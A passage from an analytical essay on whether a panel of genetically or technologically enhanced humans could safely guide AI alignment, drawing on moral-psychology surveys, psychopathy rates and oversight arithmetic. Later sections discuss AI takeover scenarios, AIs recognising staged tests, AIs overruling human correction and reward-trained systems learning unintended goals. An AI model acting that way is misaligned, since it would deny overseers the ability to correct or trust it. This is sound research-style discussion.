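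The paragraphs it picked out are more informative than its totals. Some describe theft that people admire. According to one account, Pashtun adults encourage children to steal from other houses and regard success as a sign of self-reliance. According to another, the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity, and regard healers as their heroes. Alfano and colleagues suggest that such cases show one moral rule competing with another, rather than a society rejecting a rule outright. This is plausible for daring thieves, whom people admire for their courage, but less convincing for the !Kung, because the account says they don't value this kind of bravery at all.

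Other critics object to starting with a fixed list. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* (2025) questions whether theories of universal moral foundations represent the full range of concerns in non-Western societies. It starts instead from ancient lists of acts that people believed would bring divine punishment, and looks for categories in those texts. *Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries* similarly criticizes questionnaires that measure one set of foundations everywhere, because researchers who look for common patterns may overlook ideas specific to one place. A study can find complete agreement on seven rules while people disagree about an eighth that nobody asked about. Bloom's examples of what the seven leave out are sex and the treatment of the dead, on which people hold very strong views. Neither paper's criticism shows that the seven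 rules are absent anywhere.

### What people put first

We can't predict much about people's hard choices from the rules they hold unless we also know what they would give up to follow them. Curry and colleagues could not measure this, but their impression was that societies differed in whether family or the group came first, and that the duty to take revenge sometimes gave way to the wish to keep the group together. Earlier surveys of the anthropological record that they cite found that 48 of 80 societies prescribed revenge, and that vengeance by a victim's kin was legitimate in 90 of 168 societies and a moral duty in 38.

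The psychologist Shalom Schwartz has studied people's priorities by asking them how important various values are as guiding principles in their lives. He treats a value as a broad goal, such as security, tradition, power or the welfare of others, and looks at its importance compared with the rest. His main finding is that these goals are related in much the same way in many countries. For instance, people who care a lot about power tend to care less about the welfare of everyone, while tradition and conformity tend to go together. Individuals and countries differ in which goals they put first.

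This common structure gives the proposal some support, because it suggests that people understand one another's choices. But two panel members could agree that the pursuit of power conflicts with concern for outsiders and still choose opposite sides. Schwartz's 1992 survey in 20 countries also relied partly on students, who may be more like one another than their parents or grandparents are.

People in different countries agree more on how crimes rank. The supplement to Curry and colleagues' 60-society study describes an earlier survey that asked people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia to rate the seriousness of various offences. The survey reported general agreement on how far each act should be tolerated and on how the acts ranked.

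People who rank choices in the same order can still make different decisions. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. They found the same qualitative pattern of preferences in every country, but its strength varied substantially. Suppose 90 per cent of people in one country accept the easier of two sacrifices and 60 per cent accept the harder one, while in another country the figures are 60 and 30 per cent. The order is the same, but a majority would accept the harder sacrifice in the first country and reject it in the second. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so respondents did not face the consequences of their choices.

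*Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021), a review of the psychology of moral judgment, proposes an account that fits all this. Humans may share several moral concerns because of their evolutionary past, while each society emphasises some of them more than others, depending on its history, religion and institutions. A panel that judges what is valuable mostly has to decide how much weight to give each concern. Its members may all care about both freedom and equality, but the government is asking them how much of one to give up for the other.

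### Choices with money at stake

Economists often prefer to watch people give up money, because people can easily claim values they don't act on. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and a second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran this and similar games in small-scale societies, including groups who lived by hunting, herding or small farming. They found that people generally did not behave as purely selfish players would, but behaviour differed a good deal between groups. Curry and colleagues cite this work as evidence that equal shares are a common solution in many cultures.

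An equal offer is still poor evidence that someone is generous. Suppose a selfish player has 100 coins to divide. He is sure the other player will accept 50, but thinks there is only an even chance she will accept 20. Offering 50 leaves him with 50 coins for certain, while offering 20 would leave him with 80 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 40 on average, so he offers half. If the rules change so that she can't refuse, he will keep everything. Some of the equal offers in these games may therefore come from the second player's power to refuse.

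The largest survey of this kind of preference asks about giving with no threat of refusal. For *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) surveyed about 80,000 people in 76 countries that contain roughly 90 per cent of the world's population. To measure altruism, they asked people how much of an unexpected gift of 1,000 euros, or a comparable sum in their own currency, they would donate to a good cause, and how willing they were to give to good causes without getting anything back. No money changed hands, but the researchers had chosen these questions because the answers predicted what people did in earlier experiments with real money.

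Country averages differed by at least one standard deviation on every preference, and about 80 per cent of all pairs of countries differed significantly in altruism. Yet most of the variation was within countries. Differences between countries accounted for 13.5 per cent of the variation in patience, the largest share, and for 12.3 per cent in altruism, 12.0 per cent in willingness to return favours, 8.2 per cent in trust, and 7.0 per cent in willingness to punish or take revenge.

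If altruism scores roughly follow a bell curve, two people picked at random from the whole sample differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average, and two from the same country differ by about 1.06. A twelve-member government drawn from one country would therefore disagree about generosity almost as much as one drawn from twelve countries.

These shares are somewhat too low, because people answer the same question differently on different days, and this noise is counted as variation within countries. Falk and colleagues estimate that the share between countries would still be below one half after correcting for the noise. For example, if half of the measured variation in altruism were noise, the share would double to about 25 per cent. Two people from the same country would then differ in their real altruism by about 13 per cent less than two people from anywhere.

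Figures like these show only that nationality explains little of the variation in values. They don't show that people everywhere are much the same, though defenders of a shared human nature sometimes cite them as evidence of this. If some people were one metre tall and others ten, most variation in height would still lie within countries, as long as every country had both. The survey also measures each person against the human average, so it can't show whether the whole human range is narrow compared with what an AI might value.

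Another result is relevant to enhancement. People who rated themselves better at mathematics also reported more altruism, by about 0.04 standard deviations for each point on an 11-point scale, and their willingness to punish or take revenge rose by almost exactly the same amount. Someone who rated themselves five points higher would on average score about 0.2 standard deviations higher on both measures. The link could partly come from the way people use scales, since someone who likes to choose high numbers will seem good at mathematics, kind and vengeful. If the link is real, more able people would bring somewhat stronger feelings of both kinds to the panel.

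Measures with the same name may also give different results. Another international survey asks people how much they resemble someone who thinks it important to do something for the good of society. Across 35 countries, the answers had a correlation of only 0.20 with Falk and colleagues' measure of altruism, which is too weak to rule out chance. A committee that wanted altruistic members would have to decide which measure to use.

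### People who lack ordinary concern for others

Averages can also hide a small number of people who are very different from everyone else. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include a lack of remorse, shallow emotions and often superficial charm. Someone with psychopathy may be able to state all seven of Curry and colleagues' rules without caring about them.

*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies of 11,497 people outside prisons and clinics. It estimated that 4.5 per cent of adults have psychopathy, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 7.9 per cent. Rates in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 per cent. The rate was 7.9 per cent for men and 2.9 per cent for women.

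Much of the uncertainty comes from how researchers decide who counts as a psychopath. Studies that used the standard checklist, the PCL-R, or its short version gave a combined rate of only 1.2 per cent. For the full checklist, an assessor interviews the person, consults records and scores 20 items, for a total between 0 and 40, with 30 as the usual threshold. Robert Hare developed the checklist with prisoners, and it includes items such as juvenile delinquency and revoked parole, so a cruel and remorseless banker who has never been arrested may score below the threshold.

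Studies using other methods, mostly personality questionnaires, gave a rate of 5.4 per cent. Questionnaires can detect callous people with clean records, but they depend on honest answers from people who may lie easily. Some studies also set the threshold relative to other people, such as two standard deviations above the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of the comparison group will exceed that threshold, however kind or cruel the group is.

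The type of people in a study matters too. When Sanz-García and colleagues accounted for this, the difference between instruments fell just short of statistical significance, so part of it may be due to who took which test. In the later *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by applying six definitions to the same 682 people. The rates were low under all six. Many researchers now think that psychopathy is a matter of degree, in which case there is no exact number of psychopaths, just as there is no exact number of tall people.

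Even a low rate of psychopathy matters for a group. If a share *p* of the population is psychopathic, the chance that at least one of twelve people drawn at random is psychopathic is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹².

| Estimate used | Rate | Chance of at least one among twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Standard checklist | 1.2% | 13% |
| All studies combined | 4.5% | 42% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 49% |
| Staff of companies and other organisations | 12.9% | 81% |

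The last row is the least certain, because it comes from three studies with a total of 668 managers, purchasing staff and employees of an advertising agency. But it illustrates why a chosen panel may be worse than a random one. Boldness and charm can help someone win a competitive post, and people who want control over others have more reason to apply. A chosen panel may also be better, because the committee choosing it can check records, talk to former colleagues and reject anyone who worries them.

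These effects could cancel out. Suppose that 4.5 per cent of the population has psychopathy, that the rate among applicants is twice as high, and that the committee detects half of the cases without rejecting anyone else. The chance of at least one psychopath among the twelve would be 44 per cent, slightly higher than with no selection. If the committee instead drew names from the whole population and applied the same screening, the chance would fall to about 24 per cent.

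A single psychopath would not necessarily ruin the panel, because outside experts could still check his technical work and his eleven colleagues could outvote him on a moral question. He would be much more dangerous on a panel with lasting power, where he could make secret alliances and get rid of his rivals one at a time. But a panel without any psychopaths could still abuse its position. The students in the Swiss experiments became more selfish with more power, and there is no reason to think most of them had a personality disorder.

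### From everyday rules to a galaxy

All of these studies use familiar situations, such as a relative in need, a stolen cow or a gift of 1,000 euros. The panel would face choices that no society has had to make, and rules that are compatible in a village may conflict there. Suppose a spacecraft reaches a galaxy that nobody owns. Respecting prior possession could mean giving it to whoever arrived first, dividing disputed resources could mean giving everyone a share, and being loyal could mean claiming it for the crew's own people. All three rules are on Curry and colleagues' list, but we cannot tell which should take priority from the finding that people everywhere approve of them.

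The survey of altruism has a similar gap. It measures how much people would give to a good cause but not which cause they would choose, so someone who would give 300 euros to convert unbelievers gets the same score as someone who would give as much to campaign against religion. The choice of cause hardly matters to anyone else when a person has 1,000 euros to spend, but it might be the only thing that matters when a person has a galaxy to spend, because values that agree on ordinary choices can diverge in extreme cases.

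Large resources could also make some differences disappear, since some respondents may donate less than others only because they have rent to pay.

Present disagreement is also weak evidence of what people would think after reflection. Where there are no police or courts, a family that never takes revenge may invite further attacks, and people there may sincerely believe that revenge is a duty. Their descendants in a country with reliable courts may think it barbaric. On reflection, the two groups might find that they both wanted safety and disagreed only about how to get it. Others might value revenge for its own sake and still want it even when it served no practical purpose.

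Reflection can also undo existing agreement. Nearly every society approves of putting one's family first, and Bloom's utilitarian friends presumably grew up with that rule and later argued themselves out of it. Researchers could study a small part of this process by measuring people's priorities before and after several years of careful discussion, with each culture in a separate group. If the groups moved closer together without influencing one another, that would be better evidence of convergence than any survey of what people believe now.

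## Limiting the role, the speed and the power of enhanced humans

Nobody has run such a study, and supporters of enhancement don't propose to wait for one. A government could instead assume that the twelve have all the faults described so far, and arrange their work so that those faults do little harm. Similarly, a bank can't tell which cashiers would steal if they had the chance, so it counts the money every evening and requires two people to open the vault.

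Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar approach in *Why would making humans smarter help?*. They want researchers who are just clever enough to figure out how to build a superintelligence that is aligned and stays aligned. These researchers would not have to become superintelligences themselves, or preserve their sanity and values while their minds grew millions of times larger. Other people could probably still understand them fairly well.

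The remaining problem is human alignment "in the weak sense", which consists of principal-agent problems and bad incentives. A principal-agent problem arises when someone hires a person whose interests differ from hers and whom she can't fully watch. For example, a roofer earns more if a roof needs replacing, and the homeowner can't easily climb up and check whether it does. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such problems to be tractable if the researchers start out visibly altruistic and charitable, their intelligence rises only slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives. They don't describe the institution. They also grant that a power grab is a reasonable fear and that solving these problems wouldn't necessarily be easy.

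### Whether anyone can verify altruism

The condition about altruism only makes sense if enhancement begins with adults, because an embryo can't show altruism. But the most feasible route may be genetic. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, expects this in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, the second of his two 2025 essays on how amplification might lower or raise existential risk. If he is right, a committee would have to judge the altruism of adults who were already cleverer than its members.

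*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay on enhancing people with brain-computer interfaces, suggests several signs to look for in adults who have not yet been enhanced, including a long career helping others, skill at observing one's own mind, and good reports from close friends and relatives. Software might also detect empathy from tiny facial movements, though current programs do this poorly. The essay concedes that anyone who relies on these signs is "still trusting someone to be Good".

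A commenter on the essay would also select for a record of keeping promises, especially promises that required sacrifice and that the person expected no reward for keeping. The commenter worries that kindness alone could go wrong as a mind grows. A person who cares about welfare in general, but has no particular commitment to the people who already exist, might conclude that killing them and using their atoms for something else would do more good. The essay's author doubted that a kind mind would do this, but agreed that promise-keeping mattered and admitted to having no principled way to select for it. The author knew of nobody except Yudkowsky who would be a good starting point, which is too few for a plan that needs twelve people.

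It makes sense to choose members of a technical panel for keeping their promises, since they don't need to share the public's values if they reliably hand over the design and then step down. But this trait is hard to verify, because the best evidence is promises someone kept when nobody would have known if she had broken them, and these leave no record. It also reveals little about a moral judge, who may keep every promise and still be wrong about how chickens should be treated. For someone given lasting power, the most important promise is to give it up, and a lifetime of keeping smaller promises is weak evidence that she would do so.

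Good rules can partly make up for poor screening. In the earlier invented example, 38 per cent of the candidates who passed a weak test would abuse lasting power, so a panel of twelve would almost certainly include at least one of them. If the panel needs seven votes to act, abusers will control it about one time in eight, but if it needs nine, that falls to about one time in a hundred. With the better test, only 6 per cent of those who passed would abuse lasting power, and even a seven-vote rule would keep the chance of abusers controlling the panel below one in 500,000.

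These figures assume that each member's conduct is independent of the others', which is hard to believe of twelve people who hold the same power in the same building. The experiments on power suggest that it makes many people more selfish, and members can also persuade one another that they deserve more. A voting rule protects well against a few bad members but poorly against a change that affects all twelve.

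### Who sets the pace

If intelligence rises slowly, other people have time to notice changes in an enhanced person's character and halt the enhancement before the next step. A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* describes a strict form of this safeguard for minds that can modify themselves. Before each change, the mind leaves behind an unmodified copy of itself, which examines the changed version and can undo the change. The changed version has to remain honest about what it has become. An even older copy could advise this one, which would still decide whether to undo the change.

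This could work for brain emulations, though undoing a change might mean ending the changed mind's life. With biological adults, a programme could approximate it by enhancing six of its twelve members and leaving the other six unenhanced for five years. The unenhanced members would know their colleagues well enough to notice new arrogance or coldness, but they might have no way to reverse it. Nobody can reverse changes made to embryos, and each step takes a generation.

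Estimates of how long the genetic route would take vary widely. In the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one participant thought that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within five or ten years, after which the children would still have to grow up. Another made what he called a wild guess of about fifty years, because he expected a generation with small changes to reach adulthood in good health before anyone achieved larger ones. His scenario illustrates what going slowly would involve.

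Few governments would wait that long while their rivals built superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that the AI race has to stop first, rather than continue alongside enhancement. They don't consider enhancement a plan for surviving a breakthrough in 2028 or 2032, and they think even enhanced researchers probably couldn't design a safe superintelligence during an arms race. The condition about speed therefore depends on what AI developers and their governments do, and the panel can't meet it through good conduct alone.

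Governments might get better at pausing human enhancement if they practised while the stakes were still small. Dai made a similar argument about pausing AI development. When someone suggested saving a pause until AI was capable enough to help more, he answered that there need not be only one, since an early pause would build infrastructure and set a precedent for later ones.

Enhancement could also speed up the AI race. Benson-Tilsen notes that if some countries enhance their people and don't share the method, others may push ahead with AI to avoid falling behind. AI developers may also hurry because they fear enhanced people will replace or stop them. A participant in the discussion suspected that the research would need a country advanced enough to do it well but small enough not to interfere with a large investor, such as Singapore or Costa Rica. If so, the most permissive government could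 determine how fast everyone else moves.

The panel's job also affects when enhancement stops. A technical panel can stop once it is able to solve its problem. A panel of moral judges could always sincerely report that its questions require a little more intelligence, and outsiders could not tell whether this was true. A panel with lasting power would decide for itself how far to go.

### Who oversees people cleverer than their overseers

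Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons why institutions might lose control of very intelligent people. Their mistakes and lies are hard to notice. Society's usual arguments and ways of teaching values may not work on them, and it may be unable to punish them. It may also fail to convince them that the world is sane enough not to need saving by reckless means. Oversight may therefore work badly if enhanced people don't think their overseers deserve to be in charge.

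*HIA and X-risk part 1* speculates that some clever children lose faith in society because schools stifle them, classmates bully them, and adults ignore the rules they claim to follow. With few peers, some may then be drawn to ambitious projects that need no one's permission. The essay does not claim to know how common this is. If the speculation is right, a well-designed institution for people enhanced before birth would have to begin with their schools.

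Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, which helps the overseers of a technical panel. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Similarly, a computer could check a proof that had taken the panel ten years to find. However, the proof would show only that the design meets some definition of accepting correction. People would still have to judge whether the definition captures what they want, and a dishonest panel would hide a flaw in the definition. The government could pay a separate group of equally able people to look for such flaws, though they might share the panel's blind spots or make a secret deal with it.

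Moral arguments are much harder to check. Dai describes philosophy as a tree of arguments, counterarguments and replies that grows exponentially, and nobody knows how much of it one must explore to settle a question. If every argument gets three replies, the tenth round contains 59,049 replies. Philosophers who have read the same part of the tree still disagree about the conclusion. Dai worries that AIs will produce more philosophy than people can read, and that many people will then let the AIs decide. A prolific panel could have the same effect on a smaller scale.

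Adding overseers helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose an auditor, a court and a newspaper each miss one in five abuses in work they can follow. If their failures are independent, only one abuse in 125 gets past all three. But if half of the panel's work is too difficult for any of the three to follow, slightly more than half of the abuses will get past them, even if they are all honest and well funded.

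A government could use a chain of overseers so that no one has to supervise someone far more capable. Ordinary officials would supervise slightly enhanced people, who would supervise more capable ones, and so on up to the panel. If each level has a 5 per cent chance of being unable to control the next, a chain of three links holds 86 per cent of the time and a chain of ten only 60 per cent. This favours the modest enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, since a panel one or two steps beyond Einstein would need only a short chain.

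None of these arrangements applies to a panel with lasting power. The panel's power isn't lasting if overseers can dismiss its members or reverse its decisions, and without those powers overseers can only watch. The condition about institutions therefore rules this job out, unless it can be met by rules that the twelve impose on themselves and could repeal.

### Whether the technical job leads to the others

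A panel that does only technical work may still end up judging what is valuable or holding power, depending partly on what it designs. A corrigible AI accepts correction and direction from the people responsible for it. This leaves moral questions open but gives enormous power to whoever directs the AI, so designing one could lead to the job of holding lasting power. Carlsmith contrasts this with what Yudkowsky calls a Sovereign, an AI that wants exactly what people would want after reflection and so needs no further human input. Its designers would still have to specify what counts as good reflection, which would involve them in judging what is valuable.

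In his discussion with Dai, Christiano drew a related distinction between the people who train an AI to be helpful and the people who later use it, like the engineers who build a Google service and the strangers who visit it. Training the engineers well makes the AI safer, but Christiano saw little sense in replacing the users with highly trained supervisors, because the AI is supposed to help the users get what they want. He added that the AI would serve users imperfectly if the engineers had imperfect motives. The twelve would be the engineers in this comparison, and they could secretly designate themselves as the users.

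Another exchange in the same discussion shows that this can happen without a secret plan. Shah hoped to train the humans who supervise AIs so well that they would no longer have human safety problems. Their AIs would learn from them to consider whether people were ready for a new technology before providing it. Dai asked whether the supervisors would also have to stop everyone else from running AIs without this training, and Shah said they probably would. Dai replied that such a position carries a high risk of corruption. Shah agreed that this could be a problem but wasn't sure it ruled out the idea. The plan to train supervisors had become a plan for gatekeepers of all AI, which neither man had set out to propose.

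Some plans give enhanced people power from the start. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* proposes that an enhanced person carry out a "pivotal act", a decisive step that secures the future, and then leave humanity to reflect at length with as little interference as possible. This plan requires someone to take enough power to secure the future and then use it for nothing else.

A government could divide the work by having one group design the AI, another build it, and elected officials decide whose instructions it accepts. It could also publish the design so that other countries could check it for hidden loyalties. But publishing it would help anyone who wanted to build the same AI without its safeguards, while keeping it secret would mean that very few people could spot a betrayal. I don't see a way to avoid this trade-off entirely, though inspectors from rival countries could examine a secret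 design together.

### Checks instead of shared values

Carlsmith suggests seeing alignment as partly a problem about the balance of power. If the danger lies in what one party can do without anyone's consent, the exact content of its values matters less. People have always lived together without wanting exactly the same things. They might or might not like what their neighbours would do as superintelligent dictators, but their way of life includes "a heavy dose of not having to find out". Their coexistence depends largely on laws, incentives and the ability of others to resist, though Carlsmith also gives shared moral norms some of the credit.

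This helps explain how people who disagree about the ideal galaxy can live as neighbours. It also means a government could make sure that nobody gets to optimise the future alone, rather than look for twelve panel members whose values are safe under extreme optimisation.

A balance can fail suddenly, however. Suppose three groups control 49, 41 and 10 per cent of a country's strength, and any majority can impose its will. The smallest group has as much influence as the largest, because any two of the three can form a majority. If the largest group gains just two points from the smallest, it has a majority alone. An enhanced group that becomes a little more productive each year could therefore seem harmless for a long time and then become strong enough to impose its will without allies.

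Carlsmith himself warns against taking too much comfort from a balance of power. Many AIs might share the world, one wanting staples, another wanting thumbtacks, and so on, all trading and fighting. That might be better than a world with only one of them, but perhaps not by much, and all the humans might be dead. He concludes that goodness needs enough strength to protect itself, though it doesn't need to rule.

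Two rival panels of enhanced people might keep each other in check for centuries, or they might divide the galaxies between them and leave ordinary people with nothing. They would have little reason to include people who had nothing to offer and could not resist. A balance of power can protect the public only if the public controls something the panels need, such as the power stations that run their machines. Groups that can block one another may also fail to act in an emergency or may go to war.

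### Enhancing many people or a chosen few

A government could also strengthen the public by enhancing as many people as possible. Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement is available to anyone, because he thinks restricting it to good people is largely infeasible and would justifiably cause conflict. His argument that the majority could keep restraining a few who deviate depends on this assumption.

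*HIA and X-risk part 1* gives further reasons for optimism about institutions. More intelligence should make societies richer, and richer societies can afford to monitor dangerous research, negotiate treaties and think about the long term. As evidence, it cites the centuries-long trend towards better health, more liberty and less war, which industrial wealth may have caused. The evidence is mixed, because the same wealth paid for two world wars and thousands of nuclear weapons. It also points out that a country can't try a hundred constitutions to see which works best over a century. People have to get such things right in very few attempts, which makes careful thought more valuable.

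He expects that AI researchers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from a large number of plainly smarter people. That would be useful if the warnings were correct, but people might defer just as readily to a mistaken group. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists the danger that society might have too much confidence in a close community of early enhanced people, who might wrongly persuade everyone to let them pursue advanced AI.

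The second essay also describes how enhancement could weaken institutions even if enhanced people behaved well:

- Citizens might fight over whether to permit it, and countries might fight over who has it, just when they needed to cooperate on AI.
- People without it might feel that they no longer had any say in the future and stop standing up for their values.
- Enhanced people might face persecution and become antisocial or reckless in response.
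- Research might speed up more than regulation, because regulators need time to persuade the public and negotiate, and cleverness does little to shorten this.

The last of these could have a threshold, as in the example with three groups. For years, regulators may keep up with people who evade the rules, as tax authorities try to do, and then quickly lose the ability to stop them.

Benson-Tilsen's general answer to such lists is that if a society reliably turns greater ability into harm, something is deeply wrong with it, and finding and fixing the problem would also take brainpower. This is a fair reason not to give up on enhancement, but the conflicts could begin with the first enhanced children, decades before they are old enough to help fix anything.

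His assumption of wide access is also hard to combine with the conditions that Yudkowsky and Soares set. They want altruistic people to become more intelligent slowly, so someone has to choose those people and control the pace. If enhancement is open to anyone, parents will make that choice, and some will want the largest increase available. A government could partly reconcile the two by allowing enhancement for everyone but hiring only altruistic people for the panel. The panel's twelve members would then have many equals outside it who could follow their work, but nobody would control the overall pace of enhancement.

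### Changing what surrounds the panel

In his reply to Dai, Christiano suggested several measures that don't depend on finding trustworthy people. Researchers could study how to deliberate well and which pressures corrupt human values. He expected AI systems to do most of this work eventually, but thought a lot of damage could occur before then. Developers could also make AIs better at helping people clarify what they want, and governments could change institutions and policies to reduce the pressure on human values.

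He thought default settings might make a huge difference, because many people have no strong views on how their preferences should change. For example, every AI that advises the panel could by default present the best case against its own recommendation. Members would have to deliberately switch this off, and an overseer could ask them why.

Christiano's remaining suggestion was to give very wise people more influence, either by helping them acquire resources or by letting them earn others' trust. Trust is easier to take back than a fortune or an army, because people can simply stop listening to an adviser who disappoints them. Influence based on trust therefore suits a panel that judges what is valuable, provided that the government remains free to ignore the panel.

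Such ideas are hard to turn into policy. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* says that many good proposals for making humanity wiser once it has powerful AI will probably look like governance proposals, but its author had no great ideas for how to bring them about. Dai doubts that public deliberation can be organised so that better arguments win, because people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thinks this would require at least an account of correct reflection so convincing that everyone ends up accepting it.

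That may be true if the aim is to reach the right answer, but a government that only wants to avoid irreversible mistakes can do a good deal without such an account. It could refuse to build any of the panel's verdicts into an AI until ten years had passed and a second panel, with different members and no contact with the first, had reached the same verdict. A manipulator would then have to keep both panels deceived for a decade. Two honest panels might still agree on something false, so the government would also need an AI that lets later generations change the verdict.

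## Whether the problem left over is smaller than the original one

With all of these safeguards, the government would still depend on twelve people whose motives it can't see. A critic can fairly say that it has moved the alignment problem from a machine to a panel. One forum user similarly argues that the people who control a corrigible AI become the system whose alignment matters, and that corrigibility therefore only adds another layer to the problem.

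But moving a problem can be progress. Before electronic calculators, an engineer could turn the multiplication of two long numbers into addition by looking up their logarithms, adding them and looking up the answer. Moving a problem can also make it worse, as when a debtor pays off one loan with another at a higher interest rate.

### What "easier" could mean

A carrier might be easier to trust because its values start closer to other people's, people better understand how it goes wrong, it changes more slowly, or people have more chances to correct it. It can have some of these advantages without the rest. For example, an old king with terrible values is easy to understand and will die within twenty years. An AI that behaves well might become very different within a week.

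Historians have recorded human greed, vanity and revenge for thousands of years, and nobody has a comparable record for AI. However, a company can copy an AI, put the copies through a thousand staged temptations and monitor their reasoning, which no committee can do with a candidate for the panel. The company learns little from such tests if the AI recognises them, just as the committee learns little from a candidate on her best behaviour.

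Humans' slowness is a clearer advantage. A person takes about twenty years to grow up and can't make a thousand copies of herself overnight, though a brain emulation could.

It is harder to say which carrier would be easier to correct. Engineers can retrain an AI that cooperates, but nobody knows how to retrain an adult who has come to enjoy power. A human ruler who resists correction still has to sleep, usually needs helpers and eventually dies. A capable AI that resists may have none of these weaknesses.

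### Starting from human values

Carlsmith compares two ways of getting better alignment research. Developers could build a trustworthy AI to do it, but they would plausibly need some success in giving AIs human-like values first. Or they could enhance human researchers, which he says "might give you human-like values by default". But he adds that anyone who thinks even the trustworthy AI would fail to solve alignment has to explain why enhanced humans would do better.

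Today's chatbots often seem kinder than people, so a sceptic might ask why human values are worth the trouble. One answer is that producing good results is different from meaning well. On a pessimistic view, the process that produces a language model's considerate reply may have nothing to do with consideration, and a more intelligent version might use its abilities for something bizarre. Humans do care about one another to some extent, and would presumably continue to care if their brains weren't changed too drastically.

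Sceptics respond that nobody can analyse a human brain and prove that it will stay kind. Someone who refuses to trust any mind she can't analyse should be just as frightened of a person with an IQ of 300 and an ordinary desire for status. This is a good objection to plans for enormous enhancement, but it is weaker against the modest enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

The two starting points may also be closer than they once seemed. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the AI company Anthropic wrote to shape the character of its Claude models, assumes that the models draw on human concepts by default because human writing is such a large part of their training. A person can know what people mean by cruelty without being averse to it, as psychopathy shows. Still, designers are closer to success if an AI already has the concepts and they only have to make it care about them.

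### Aligning AI first

Evolution left people with envy, vengefulness and a hunger for status, which is one reason to follow Dai's suggestion of shifting power from humans to AIs designed to be safe. A designer who knew how to build a mind could leave these traits out, instead of searching for twelve people in whom they are weak.

Shah was pessimistic about using AI to correct human faults because he thought it would be quite difficult to build a safe AI without relying on humans in some way to determine what counts as good behaviour. If those humans are unsafe, the AI may learn their faults.

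Dai's plan for an AI that acts on the conclusions idealised humans would reach offers some protection against bad teachers. If the real people it learned from became corrupt, it might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out the conclusions directly. But it would then be overruling living people who could no longer correct it, even if its designers had described the idealised humans badly.

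Dai does not seem committed to handing power to AI. When a forum user asked whether he was optimistic about any version of handing these problems to AIs if there were no pause, he said it would depend a lot on how aligned and capable the AI was.

Some opponents of genetic enhancement would prefer to align AI first and then have it create a legal structure that makes gene editing safe. They argue that humans are already misaligned with one another, often severely, so enhancing them without reforming institutions would make things worse by default. AI inspectors might well be able to follow the work of people too clever for ordinary officials. However, Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced researchers because they doubt that present ones can align AI. If they are right, nobody can carry out the first step of the opponents' plan. Unenhanced people would also control the AI while it drafted the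 rules, and they have the faults that the rules are supposed to guard against.

### Davidson's comparison of takeovers

Either plan could end with one party seizing all the power. In his rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a takeover by a human or a small group using AI.

Davidson starts by comparing averages, and expects the average future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person. Evolution favoured humans who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people often gain from selfishness during their lifetimes too. Developers, by contrast, reward AIs for appearing helpful and kind, and can monitor their behaviour far more closely than a society can monitor its members.

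The AIs and humans that seize power will not be typical, though. Davidson thinks we know much less about what future AIs will value than about what humans value, so AI values could be far better or far worse than he expects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human values have an average goodness of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AI values have an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If everyone below −2 seizes power when they can, about 2 per cent of humans and 16 per cent of AIs will do so. The humans who seize power will average −2.4 and the AIs −3.6, so the AIs that take over will be worse even though AIs are better on average.

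Davidson then questions this picture, because willingness to seize power depends less on someone's long-term goals than on respect for law, property and other people's freedom, which an AI with good aims might lack. Nobody knows how strongly cooperativeness correlates with good values, but if the correlation is 0.7 in humans and 0.3 in AIs, and the least cooperative 2 per cent of humans and 16 per cent of AIs seize power, the values of the humans who take over will average about −1.7 and those of the AIs about −0.4. If the correlation is the same in both, the AIs who take over have better values on average whenever it is below about 0.45.

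He has reasons to expect a strong connection between seizing power and bad values in humans. The people most likely to seize power may be unusually narcissistic, manipulative and callous, and humans are more prone than AIs to sadism and revenge. He also thinks a human ruler would be more likely than an AI to mishandle threats and binding commitments, though one who followed an AI's advice could avoid this. In the human's favour, he notes that people often behave badly as a means to something else, so a ruler who already has everything may have less reason to mistreat anyone.

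Davidson is careful about extrapolating from today's polite chatbots, because future AIs may get most of their training from automated tasks that reward efficiency, such as writing software. An AI trained this way might mainly want to make steady progress, use resources well and avoid unnecessary work. It might fill the future with things that have little value for people.

### Replies to Davidson

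The most damaging reply in the forum discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* came from evhub, who thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Alignment might be easy enough for AIs trained mostly on human text, with a little feedback on their behavior. But evhub expected developers to rely much more on rewarding results, as OpenAI had with its o1 model, and thought this would make alignment much harder. An AI that took over would then probably have worse values, so the difficulty of alignment affects how bad a takeover would be as well as how likely it is.

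Another critic disputed Davidson's claim that AIs will care about things humans can recognise. Systems trained by reward often learn goals their designers did not intend. One program meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. Somebody replied that a wrong goal can still be easy to express in human terms, as this one is. The critic agreed but expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to recognise, while admitting that this was only an intuition.

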